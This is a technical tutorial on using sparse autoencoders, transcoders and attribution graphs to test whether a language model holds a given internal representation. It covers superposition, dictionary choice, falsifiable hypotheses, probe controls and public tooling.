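# Using sparse features and circuit tracing to test whether a language model has a particular internal representation

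## What features and circuits are

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain this arithmetic in terms a person can follow. Researchers in the field may want to know whether a model internally represents a particular thing, such as the word that will end the line of verse it is writing or the fact that someone is testing it. They can rarely tell from the output alone, because a model can often produce the same text with or without that representation, so they examine the numbers inside the model. A sparse feature dictionary splits the numbers at one point in the model into parts that a person can inspect separately. Circuit tracing estimates how those parts affect one another and the output.

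### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

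*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer's computation in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result to it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the set of numbers a model computes at one layer and one token position.

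A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads, which move information between positions: a head takes something from the streams of earlier tokens and adds it to the stream of the current one. The MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. A simple choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers in the middle of this step are the neurons, and an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With x for the stream at one position, a whole layer comes to two additions:

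x′ = x + (outputs of the attention heads)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

### Concepts as directions

Some neurons in a language model respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are even less natural units to inspect than neurons. They have no special standing, because the model would behave exactly as before if one rotated the stream together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

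Most work instead assumes that a model stores a concept as a direction in the space of activations. On this view an activation h is a weighted sum,

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is the fixed direction of one concept and each a measures how strongly that concept is present on the token. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, add an argument from architecture. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a concept that lies along a direction in a single step, whereas a more tangled format would take several layers to unpick. There are apparent exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey them, among them days of the week and months, which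 seem to lie on circles and so to need two dimensions each, though that interpretation remains in dispute.

If every concept had a direction of length 1 perpendicular to all the others, the dot product of the activation with w₁ would return exactly a₁. But a space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with n for any fixed tolerance. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a readout along one direction also picks up a little of every other present concept whose direction overlaps with it.

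Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five synthetic concepts of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them with a ReLU. When all the concepts were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, as directions at right angles. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

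They thought it very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. A polysemantic neuron also does not prove that the directions for the concepts it responds to overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts whose directions are at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though the directions do not overlap.

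### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest useful example has three concepts and two dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses three colours as the concepts. Each concept has a direction of length 1 in a plane, and the directions are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −1/2. The readout for each concept is the ReLU of the dot product between the activation and that concept's direction.

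| Activation | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 2w₁ | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 2w₁ + w₂ | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| w₁ + w₂ + w₃ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the first concept is present, its interference on the other two readouts is negative, so ReLU removes it and the recovery is exact at any strength. Recovery fails when the first concept has strength 2 and the second has strength 1. The first concept adds 2 × (−1/2) = −1 to the second readout, reducing it from 1 to 0, while the second concept reduces the first readout from 2 to 1.5. An observer would conclude that the first concept is present, a bit weakly, and that the second is absent.

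The activation still contains the information, though. Subtracting the smallest dot product, −1.5, from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives the correct values, 2, 1 and 0. This method works whenever at least one of the three concepts is absent, but it requires comparing the dot products with each other, and ReLU acts on each one separately. The method fails when all three concepts are equally present, because their directions sum to zero. The activation is then identical to that of an input with none of the concepts, so no readout could distinguish the two.

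This matters more when concepts often occur together. Suppose the three concepts occur independently. If each is present on half of all tokens, two or more occur together on half of all tokens, and the scheme is close to useless. If each is present on one token in a hundred, two or more occur together on only about three tokens in ten thousand.

Real models have far more dimensions, but it still matters how many concepts are present at once. One theoretical result collected by Shi and colleagues concerns a single fixed linear readout that must recover every combination of up to k concepts present together. For a fixed error tolerance, the number of dimensions it needs grows nearly as the square of k, but only as the logarithm of the total number of concepts. A model can therefore store many concepts in relatively few dimensions as long as few of them are present at once. Sparse feature methods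 assume that any given token involves only a small part of what a model can represent.

### The sparse autoencoder

The example took its three directions as given, but in a trained model nobody knows the directions or how many there are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates a set of them from a large sample of unlabeled activations. It is a small, separate network, and the language model's weights stay fixed while it trains. The SAE learns a dictionary of features, usually many times more than the activation vector has dimensions. A feature is a learned direction together with its activation, a number that measures how strongly the direction is present on a given token. Papers often use "feature" for the model's concepts as well, which makes it easy to overlook what most needs testing, whether a given learned direction matches any concept at all.

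An SAE turns an activation x into a reconstruction x̂ in three steps:

p = Ex + b (encoder)

z = σ(p) (selection rule)

x̂ = Dz + c (decoder)

The encoder matrix E has one row per feature, and the feature's score p is the dot product of that row with the activation vector, plus a bias. This is the same operation as in the plane, except that a feature's encoder row can differ from its decoder direction. The selection rule σ sets most scores to zero, which gives z, the list of feature activations. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation, sums the results, and adds a constant vector c.

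Training adjusts all of these to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the size or the number of the active features. λ sets how much accuracy the SAE may give up for sparsity. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) notes that, for a fixed training method and dictionary size, more sparsity normally means a worse reconstruction.

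SAE designs differ most in their selection rule. The example below applies the three common rules to four features with scores of 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5.

| Rule | Scores kept | What controls how many features are active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 | a penalty on the sum of the activations |
| TopK, with k = 1 | 3.0 | k itself |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds of 0.5 | 3.0, 0.9 | learned thresholds and a penalty on the number active |

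Bricken and colleagues used ReLU with a penalty on the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). This method trains easily but underestimates the strength of every active feature. For one feature with true strength a and activation z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of 2 comes out as 1.8. ReLU also lets through small positive scores that appear when a concept is absent. Lowering the bias b removes them but lowers the genuine activations by the same amount.

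JumpReLU separates deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how strongly. It sets a score to zero below the feature's threshold and leaves it unchanged above. Its penalty counts active features (the L0 norm) and ignores their size. The loss then changes only in jumps as a threshold moves, so ordinary gradients can't be used to train the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient from scores close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK SAEs of equal sparsity.

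TopK drops the penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keep the k largest scores on each token and train only for reconstruction. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined public SAEs for the small research model Pythia-70M that keep 16 of 32,768 features on each token. An activation of zero in these SAEs may therefore mean only that 16 other features scored higher. A variant from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

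Whatever the rule, the dictionary doesn't capture all of the activation. Li found that the Pythia SAEs left 12.5% of the variance unexplained at layer 3 and 14.8% at layer 4. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing budget.

A close reconstruction would not prove that the features are the model's own, either. Gao and colleagues note that, in the limiting case, an SAE with unlimited features and one active at a time could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, yet reveal no structure. With synthetic data, experimenters know the true directions and can measure how many an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability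 in NLP*, cite an experiment with 128 such directions in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and only 23.4% at k = 50. Nobody has a list of true directions for a language model, so researchers need separate evidence that a feature matches a concept.

SAEs use a simple readout, even though the plane example shows that a more sophisticated one can recover more. Bricken and colleagues worried that a stronger algorithm could extract concepts that the model itself cannot read from its activations, since the model also uses little more than matrix multiplications and simple nonlinear functions.

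### Transcoders and circuits

An SAE describes the model's state at one point. Explaining how a feature at one layer produces a feature at a later layer requires tracing its effect through the MLP layers in between, and SAE features make this difficult. Each feature is usually a mixture of many neurons, and each neuron's response to a change depends on the rest of the input. The measured influence of one feature on another therefore holds only for the input on which it was measured. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt may show that this feature activates a later one, but it doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames would fail to do so on other prompts.

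Their remedy, the transcoder, keeps the SAE's architecture and changes what it learns to predict. It receives the input of an MLP layer and has to produce that layer's output:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

TC(x) = Dz + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

A transcoder is thus a wider, sparser imitation of the MLP layer, and its features take the place of the neurons, nonlinear function included.

Tracing now becomes a matter of following a sum. Suppose feature i in an early layer has activation zᵢ. It adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is its decoder direction. The stream only accumulates, so that term is still in it when a later layer reads it. There, feature j computes its score as the dot product of the stream with its encoder row eⱼ. The part of that score due directly to feature i is

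zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The first factor, the activation, depends on the prompt. The second is a fixed number computed from the weights alone. If it is 0.4, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 0.5 contributes 0.2, whatever else the prompt contains. Between SAE features on either side of an MLP layer, the second factor would change from prompt to prompt. Paths through attention heads work much the same way if we take as given how strongly each head attends to each position, so the calculation covers what a head moved but not why it attended where it did.

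The fixed factor belongs to the transcoder, so it is informative about the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates the MLP well. Evidence on how well transcoders do this conflicts. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, they could interpret 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. But Shi and colleagues cite a result from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, in which transcoders were strictly worse than SAEs of MLP outputs at six layers of the 2-billion-parameter model. Unequal tuning could explain either result, so it is unwise to assume that a particular transcoder is faithful because transcoders in general have done well.

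Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea across layers. A feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one, so the reconstruction for layer ℓ sums over all layers up to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)z(1) + D(2→ℓ)z(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)z(ℓ)

If each layer has its own transcoder, carrying one concept through successive layers may need a chain of near-identical features. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with seven. A single cross-layer feature can replace the chain, which makes graphs much simpler but may misrepresent the steps the model takes. Per-layer transcoders are still used, for example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), where each has 163,840 features.

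A circuit is a set of features and connections that together account for some behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". They drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Its edges are contributions of the kind just calculated. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the first letter of each word, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which the calculation leaves out.

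### A short history

The mathematics of sparse dictionaries is decades old, but its use on language models dates mostly from 2023. In September of that year, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported features that were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. In October, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a detailed study of a one-layer transformer, in which they split an MLP layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features. In 2024, another Anthropic team trained a dictionary of 34 million features on the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of them ever became active. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, of which 7% were inactive, and Dunefsky and colleagues published their work on transcoders. The present form of circuit tracing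 dates from March 2025, when Ameisen and colleagues described cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model then in commercial use.

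## Stating the hypothesis so that it can fail

A dictionary with millions of features will almost always contain one that seems to fit whatever idea a researcher has, judging by the examples that activate it most strongly. Finding such a feature is weak evidence for the idea unless the researcher has said beforehand what would count against it. For example, in the hypothesis that a model tracks whether the speaker in a text is angry, "tracks" could mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence.

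| Claim | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the activations carry the information | A simple probe tells angry speakers from calm ones in new kinds of text | The probe does no better than a control once angry and calm texts match in wording, length and topic |
| Selective: a feature, or a small group, follows it | The feature activates for angry speakers and stays inactive for sad or sarcastic ones | The feature activates just as strongly when a calm speaker quotes an insult, or misses anger that the speaker expresses politely |
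| Used: the information affects the output | Removing it changes replies to angry speakers more than removing random features does | Several ways of removing it have no more effect than random removals |
| Used in the named role: it affects the output as information about the speaker's anger | Without it, the model replies to an angry speaker as it would to a calm one | Replies change in some other way, for example by losing fluency, or change just as much when nobody is angry |

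Here, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the model uses as information about that thing. Only the last row describes a representation in this sense. The last row can also be true when an earlier one is false, because a model could spread information about anger over hundreds of features, none of them selective for anger, and still use it.

### What makes an internal state a representation

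Philosophers of cognitive science drew these distinctions long before anyone applied them to language models. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adapts three of their criteria: the activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

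The information criterion has a standard measure, the mutual information between the property Z and the activation h:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activation, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty afterwards. Nobody can compute H(Z | h) directly for a large model, but the expected loss of a probe gives an upper bound on it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property from activations. If half of all speakers are angry, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about anger. A poor probe gives a weaker lower bound, since a better one might extract more information from the same activations.

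To test whether a model uses a representation, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about one property and leaves the information about others as intact as possible. The output should then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If the model uses a representation of the subject's number, removing it should bring the two probabilities closer together. A shift to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1% might also make the output worse, but not in the expected way, because the model would still have the number right. This is the difference between the last two rows of the table. Harding's criteria have no counterpart to the selective claim, because they concern whole patterns of activation and don't require any single feature to carry the content.

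More specific hypotheses need more specific criteria. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, judge whether an internal state counts as a belief by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each a matter of degree. Accuracy means that the state is mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Coherence means that it is logically consistent and stays the same when a statement is rephrased. Uniformity means that the same method of reading it works across subjects. These criteria also apply to the angry speaker. A good candidate feature should work on plain cases, give similar values for "I'm furious" and "I'm absolutely livid", and work in emails as well as in fiction. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity on practical grounds, since a model might track truth differently in different subjects, but it would then have no single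 representation to read.

### Why the model's mistakes are informative

Harding includes misrepresentation because representations should help explain failures as well as successes. For example, suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One hypothesis is that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would change the activation so that it indicates a noun, and check whether the model judges the sentence to be more acceptable.

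Suppose a cheerful user types in capitals and the model apologises for upsetting them. If a feature represents the speaker's anger, it should be active here even though the user isn't angry, and lowering it should make the apology less likely. A feature for capital letters would also be active. To distinguish the two, the researcher can collect cheerful messages in capitals and group them by whether the model responds as if the user were angry. An anger feature should be more active in the group where it does, while a capitals feature will be equally active in both.

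Scoring a feature against the true labels counts an activation as a false alarm even when the feature correctly reflects the model's mistake. But a researcher could also excuse every false alarm as a mistake by the model. To avoid this, the researcher has to identify the model's mistakes from its behaviour before looking at the feature.

Not everyone accepts misrepresentation as part of the definition. Herrmann and Levinstein find it redundant for beliefs, since anything that represents truth can assign a statement the wrong truth value. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it as a criterion because representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. Both objections concern the definition, and comparing misread with correctly read messages is a useful test whether or not they hold.

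### Why decoding alone is weak evidence

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they assigned each word a random tag from the same set of 45 and trained probes on those tags, which a probe can learn only by memorising each word's tag. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones, so its accuracy on the real tags is better evidence of what ELMo represents.

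The control has to account for the specific shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper also trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes beat their controls. With angry and calm messages, the shortcut might be length or the website the messages came from.

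High accuracy on held-out data of the same kind is weak evidence that a classifier has found the intended representation. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for a persistent representation of a speaker's emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their classifier chose among 15 emotions and was right on 39% to 83% of held-out examples, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But the natural documents it responded to most strongly had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the training dialogues.

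Even a sound probe may detect information the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from these models with about 80% accuracy, much as they did from models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In related experiments with random starting vectors, accuracy fell to just over 60%, against a chance level of 50%. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict this model's future tokens even though it plans nothing, so the paper defines planning by two causal conditions.

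Researchers can also conclude too quickly that a model doesn't use a representation. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the nesting depth, but removing the depth direction from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position cut it by about 1 point. However, intervening inside the attention calculation showed that the depth and distance directions did help determine where the model attended. Ablating the residual stream had not revealed this, which is why the table requires several ways of removing the information.

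Dictionary features have the same weakness as probes. A feature's encoder row is a linear readout, and learning it without labels doesn't show that the model relies on the information it reads out. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started from a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

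The contrast is smaller than it appears from those figures, because Tiwari and colleagues picked the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so a large effect was to be expected. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%. Alignment with a probe was therefore only a weak guide to what the model used.

### Rival explanations

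A candidate feature for the angry speaker may be responding to a surface cue, such as capitals, swearing or exclamation marks. Research on whether models recognise that someone is testing them has the same problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) concludes, from experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, that probes for this awareness may respond to the layout of benchmark questions. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work in which training on pairs that separated format from context recovered a genuine signal of context.

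The remedy is to vary the meaning while keeping the cue fixed, or to vary the cue while keeping the meaning fixed, for instance by adding swear words to a friendly message. Sofroniew and colleagues took a message from a user who had taken Tylenol and wanted more, and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. In later layers, their direction for "terrified" was more active at the dangerous dose. They also compared "feeling" an emotion with "not feeling" it. Early layers responded to the emotion word in both cases, and only later layers reflected the negation. A feature from an early layer may therefore fail a test that one from a later layer passes.

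Correlated concepts are harder to exclude because there are so many. Angry speakers also tend to be rude, to complain and to want something done. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that on any usable set of true and false statements, being true coincides with being easy to verify online and with being believed by most Westerners. In earlier work they tested probes that seemed to detect truth and found that accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences. A test for an angry-speaker representation needs similar cases that separate anger from its correlates, such as polite fury, cheerful rudeness and a calm complaint.

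The feature may also only push the model towards an output word. A feature that raises the probability of "sorry" will be active when people are angry, and removing it will change the reply. The truth experiment by Tiwari and colleagues leaves this possibility open. In one test on 800 statements, ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. They explain this as the loss of evidence for truth, but features that merely promoted the word "True" would produce the same pattern. A further test could distinguish these explanations by changing which word the same information calls for, for example by asking for "A" when a statement is true and later for "B". Similarly, an anger feature should affect whether the model forwards a complaint to a manager, not just whether it apologises.

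Finally, the feature may concern the topic of the text, or someone other than the speaker. An essay on anger management is about anger, but its author may be calm. The confusion is worse for hypotheses about the model's own situation, where a feature for text about tests can be mistaken for one that represents being tested. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotion and the other party's emotion, neither of them specific to the user or the AI assistant. Their "anger" direction was also active while the model reasoned about a request to get young people on low incomes to gamble more, although the user had expressed no anger. It tracked the emotion relevant to the passage, so labelling it "the user is angry" would have been wrong.

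### What to fix in advance

*Case Study*, an undated checklist for SAE features, points out that researchers often argue in a circle by naming a feature after the texts that activate it most, then counting those texts as evidence for the name. It also finds that they usually see the data before choosing the threshold for calling a feature active, and rarely test related cases that should not activate it.

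The larger the dictionary, the more features will match a set of labels by chance. Suppose a researcher compares five angry messages with five calm ones. A feature that activated at random on half of all messages would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so in a dictionary of 16,384 such features, about 16 would match by luck. With twenty messages, the expected number falls to 0.016. These numbers are only illustrative, since real features are neither independent nor active half the time. But because a candidate may have matched by luck, the texts used to find it can't also confirm it.

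The test prompts should frame the concept in several ways. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines directions that supposedly capture whether a model senses that it is being tested. Directions built from different framings aligned with each other far less well than directions built from one framing with different items. The choice of prompt also changed which models appeared more aware of being tested, and adding more items of the same kind could not fix this.

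For the angry speaker, the researcher might write down the following before looking at any feature:

- The prompts are emails, dialogue and fiction, with human labels for whether the speaker is angry, and one of the three stays out of the search entirely.
- The feature counts as active if it exceeds a stated value on the last token of the speaker's turn. It must do so for at least 80% of angry speakers and at most 5% of the rest.
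- The texts without an angry speaker include sad, sarcastic and rude speakers, and calm discussions of anger.
- Ablating the feature must reduce apologies and offers to escalate by at least three times as much as ablating random features of similar activation, and must leave answers to arithmetic questions unchanged.

The numbers are arbitrary, and a researcher may have good reason to revise them after a first look at the results. The researcher then needs to test the revised hypothesis on texts that weren't used to revise it.

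## Choosing a feature dictionary and finding candidate features

A search can only find features that the dictionary contains. If it finds nothing, the model may lack the representation, or the dictionary may lack a feature for it. The researcher therefore has to choose a dictionary whose type, layers, size, sparsity, and training text suit the hypothesis.

### SAE or transcoder

An SAE trained on the residual stream is well suited to testing whether some information is present at a given layer, because it has to reconstruct everything in the stream. A transcoder may have no feature for information that attention heads move and use but the MLP layers ignore. However, a transcoder is better for tracing causes and effects. With access to both, a researcher can find a candidate feature with the SAE, then look for transcoder features that are active on the same tokens.

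Cross-layer transcoders give simpler graphs than per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained both types for their 18-layer model, with 10 million features each. In graphs for one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with the per-layer ones. This score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to error nodes.

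Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate decoder direction for every layer it writes to, so these dictionaries take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on a single H100 GPU, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. They found cross-layer transcoders at least as good as per-layer ones trained with the same compute, but they expect per-layer transcoders to give useful results too.

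### Layers, size and sparsity

The hypothesis usually suggests which layers and token positions to search. Features for particular input tokens are common in early layers, features that promote particular output words are common in late ones, and more abstract features tend to lie in between. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, searched for features that distinguish names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. In Gemma 2 2B, the best features separated the two groups increasingly well up to about layer 9, then levelled off. They measured each feature at the last token of the name, because a model that processes text from left to right can't identify Michael Jordan at "Michael".

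The largest published dictionaries have tens of millions of features. The table compares two cross-layer transcoders from Ameisen and colleagues with one that Draye, Palit and colleagues trained with their open-source software (*CLT-Forge*, 2026).

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% | 3 billion |
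| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% | 16 billion |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | under 100 | about 20–30% | 0.3 billion |

The 88 features active on each token are spread over 17 MLP layers, or about five per layer. A concept that matters only slightly on a token may not be among them. The larger dictionary for Haiku has almost twice the error of the one for the research model, so the number of features is a poor guide to quality when the models differ.

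For a given model, a larger dictionary reconstructs activations better and can represent rarer concepts. But it also makes chance matches more likely, and it may split one concept among several narrower features.

Allowing more active features per token also improves reconstruction, but it leaves more features to examine. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that wider or less sparse dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B were not much harder to interpret, judging by automatic scores. Researchers have no agreed measure of dictionary quality, so it makes sense to repeat a search at two sizes and two levels of sparsity where these exist, and to be more suspicious of a candidate that appears in only one of the four dictionaries.

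### The training text

A dictionary is unlikely to contain a feature for a concept that was rare in its training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found very few features for refusing requests in dictionaries trained only on pretraining-style text, most of which is not chat. They trained their main dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku on a mixture that included chat data.

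Ferrando and colleagues nevertheless used SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2, the model before chat training, to find features that affect refusals. The two results are compatible because these features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names, which occur in all kinds of text, so a dictionary can learn the distinction without chat data. A hypothesis about the assistant's own situation, such as whether someone is testing it, calls for a dictionary trained on chats.

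Unusual prompts cause similar trouble. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Before searching for features, a researcher should measure the reconstruction error on the test prompts, since the published average may be much lower.

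### Public dictionaries and tools

By late 2026, researchers could download dictionaries for many open-weight models. The table lists the main collections that include transcoders.

| Collection | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B and part of 27B | SAEs for every layer of the two smaller models, and some transcoders |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | SAEs and per-layer transcoders for every layer; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B only |
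| Qwen-3 transcoders | Qwen-3: 0.6B to 14B | Per-layer transcoders |
| Other circuit-tracer sets | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-OSS 20B | Both types for the first two models; cross-layer only for GPT-OSS |

Gemma Scope 2 is the most systematic of these. At every layer, it offers dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, each with a target of 10 or 100 active features per token. At four layers of each model, the SAEs for the residual stream have up to a million features. McDougall and colleagues also adapted every dictionary to the chat version of its model by training the dictionary further on the model's responses to users' prompts.

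Circuit-tracer is an open-source library that computes attribution graphs, displays them and lets the user change feature activations. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but support for Gemma 3 depends on a slower, experimental part of the library.

CLT-Forge handles the earlier step of training a cross-layer transcoder and passes the result to circuit-tracer. The Llama dictionary in the table above took 17 hours to train on eight H100s. Compression reduced its training activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4.

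Neuronpedia is a website where you can browse features and run experiments on them without installing anything. In November 2026 it hosted SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.3 70B, and offered a search over more than 50 million features and other vectors. It can generate graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include interpretable attention features as well as transcoder features.

### Five ways to find candidates

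The quickest way to find candidate features is to search their labels. Neuronpedia can match a phrase such as "unknown person" against the automatic descriptions of features, which a language model typically writes after seeing the texts that activate each feature most. Ameisen and colleagues found labels written by people more reliable, but even those can be wrong. From example texts, they first thought one Haiku feature represented sums ending in 5, because of the numbers that followed it. When they plotted its activation on all two-digit additions, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A label can therefore describe what tends to come next instead of what the feature responds to. A label search also misses any feature whose description uses unexpected words.

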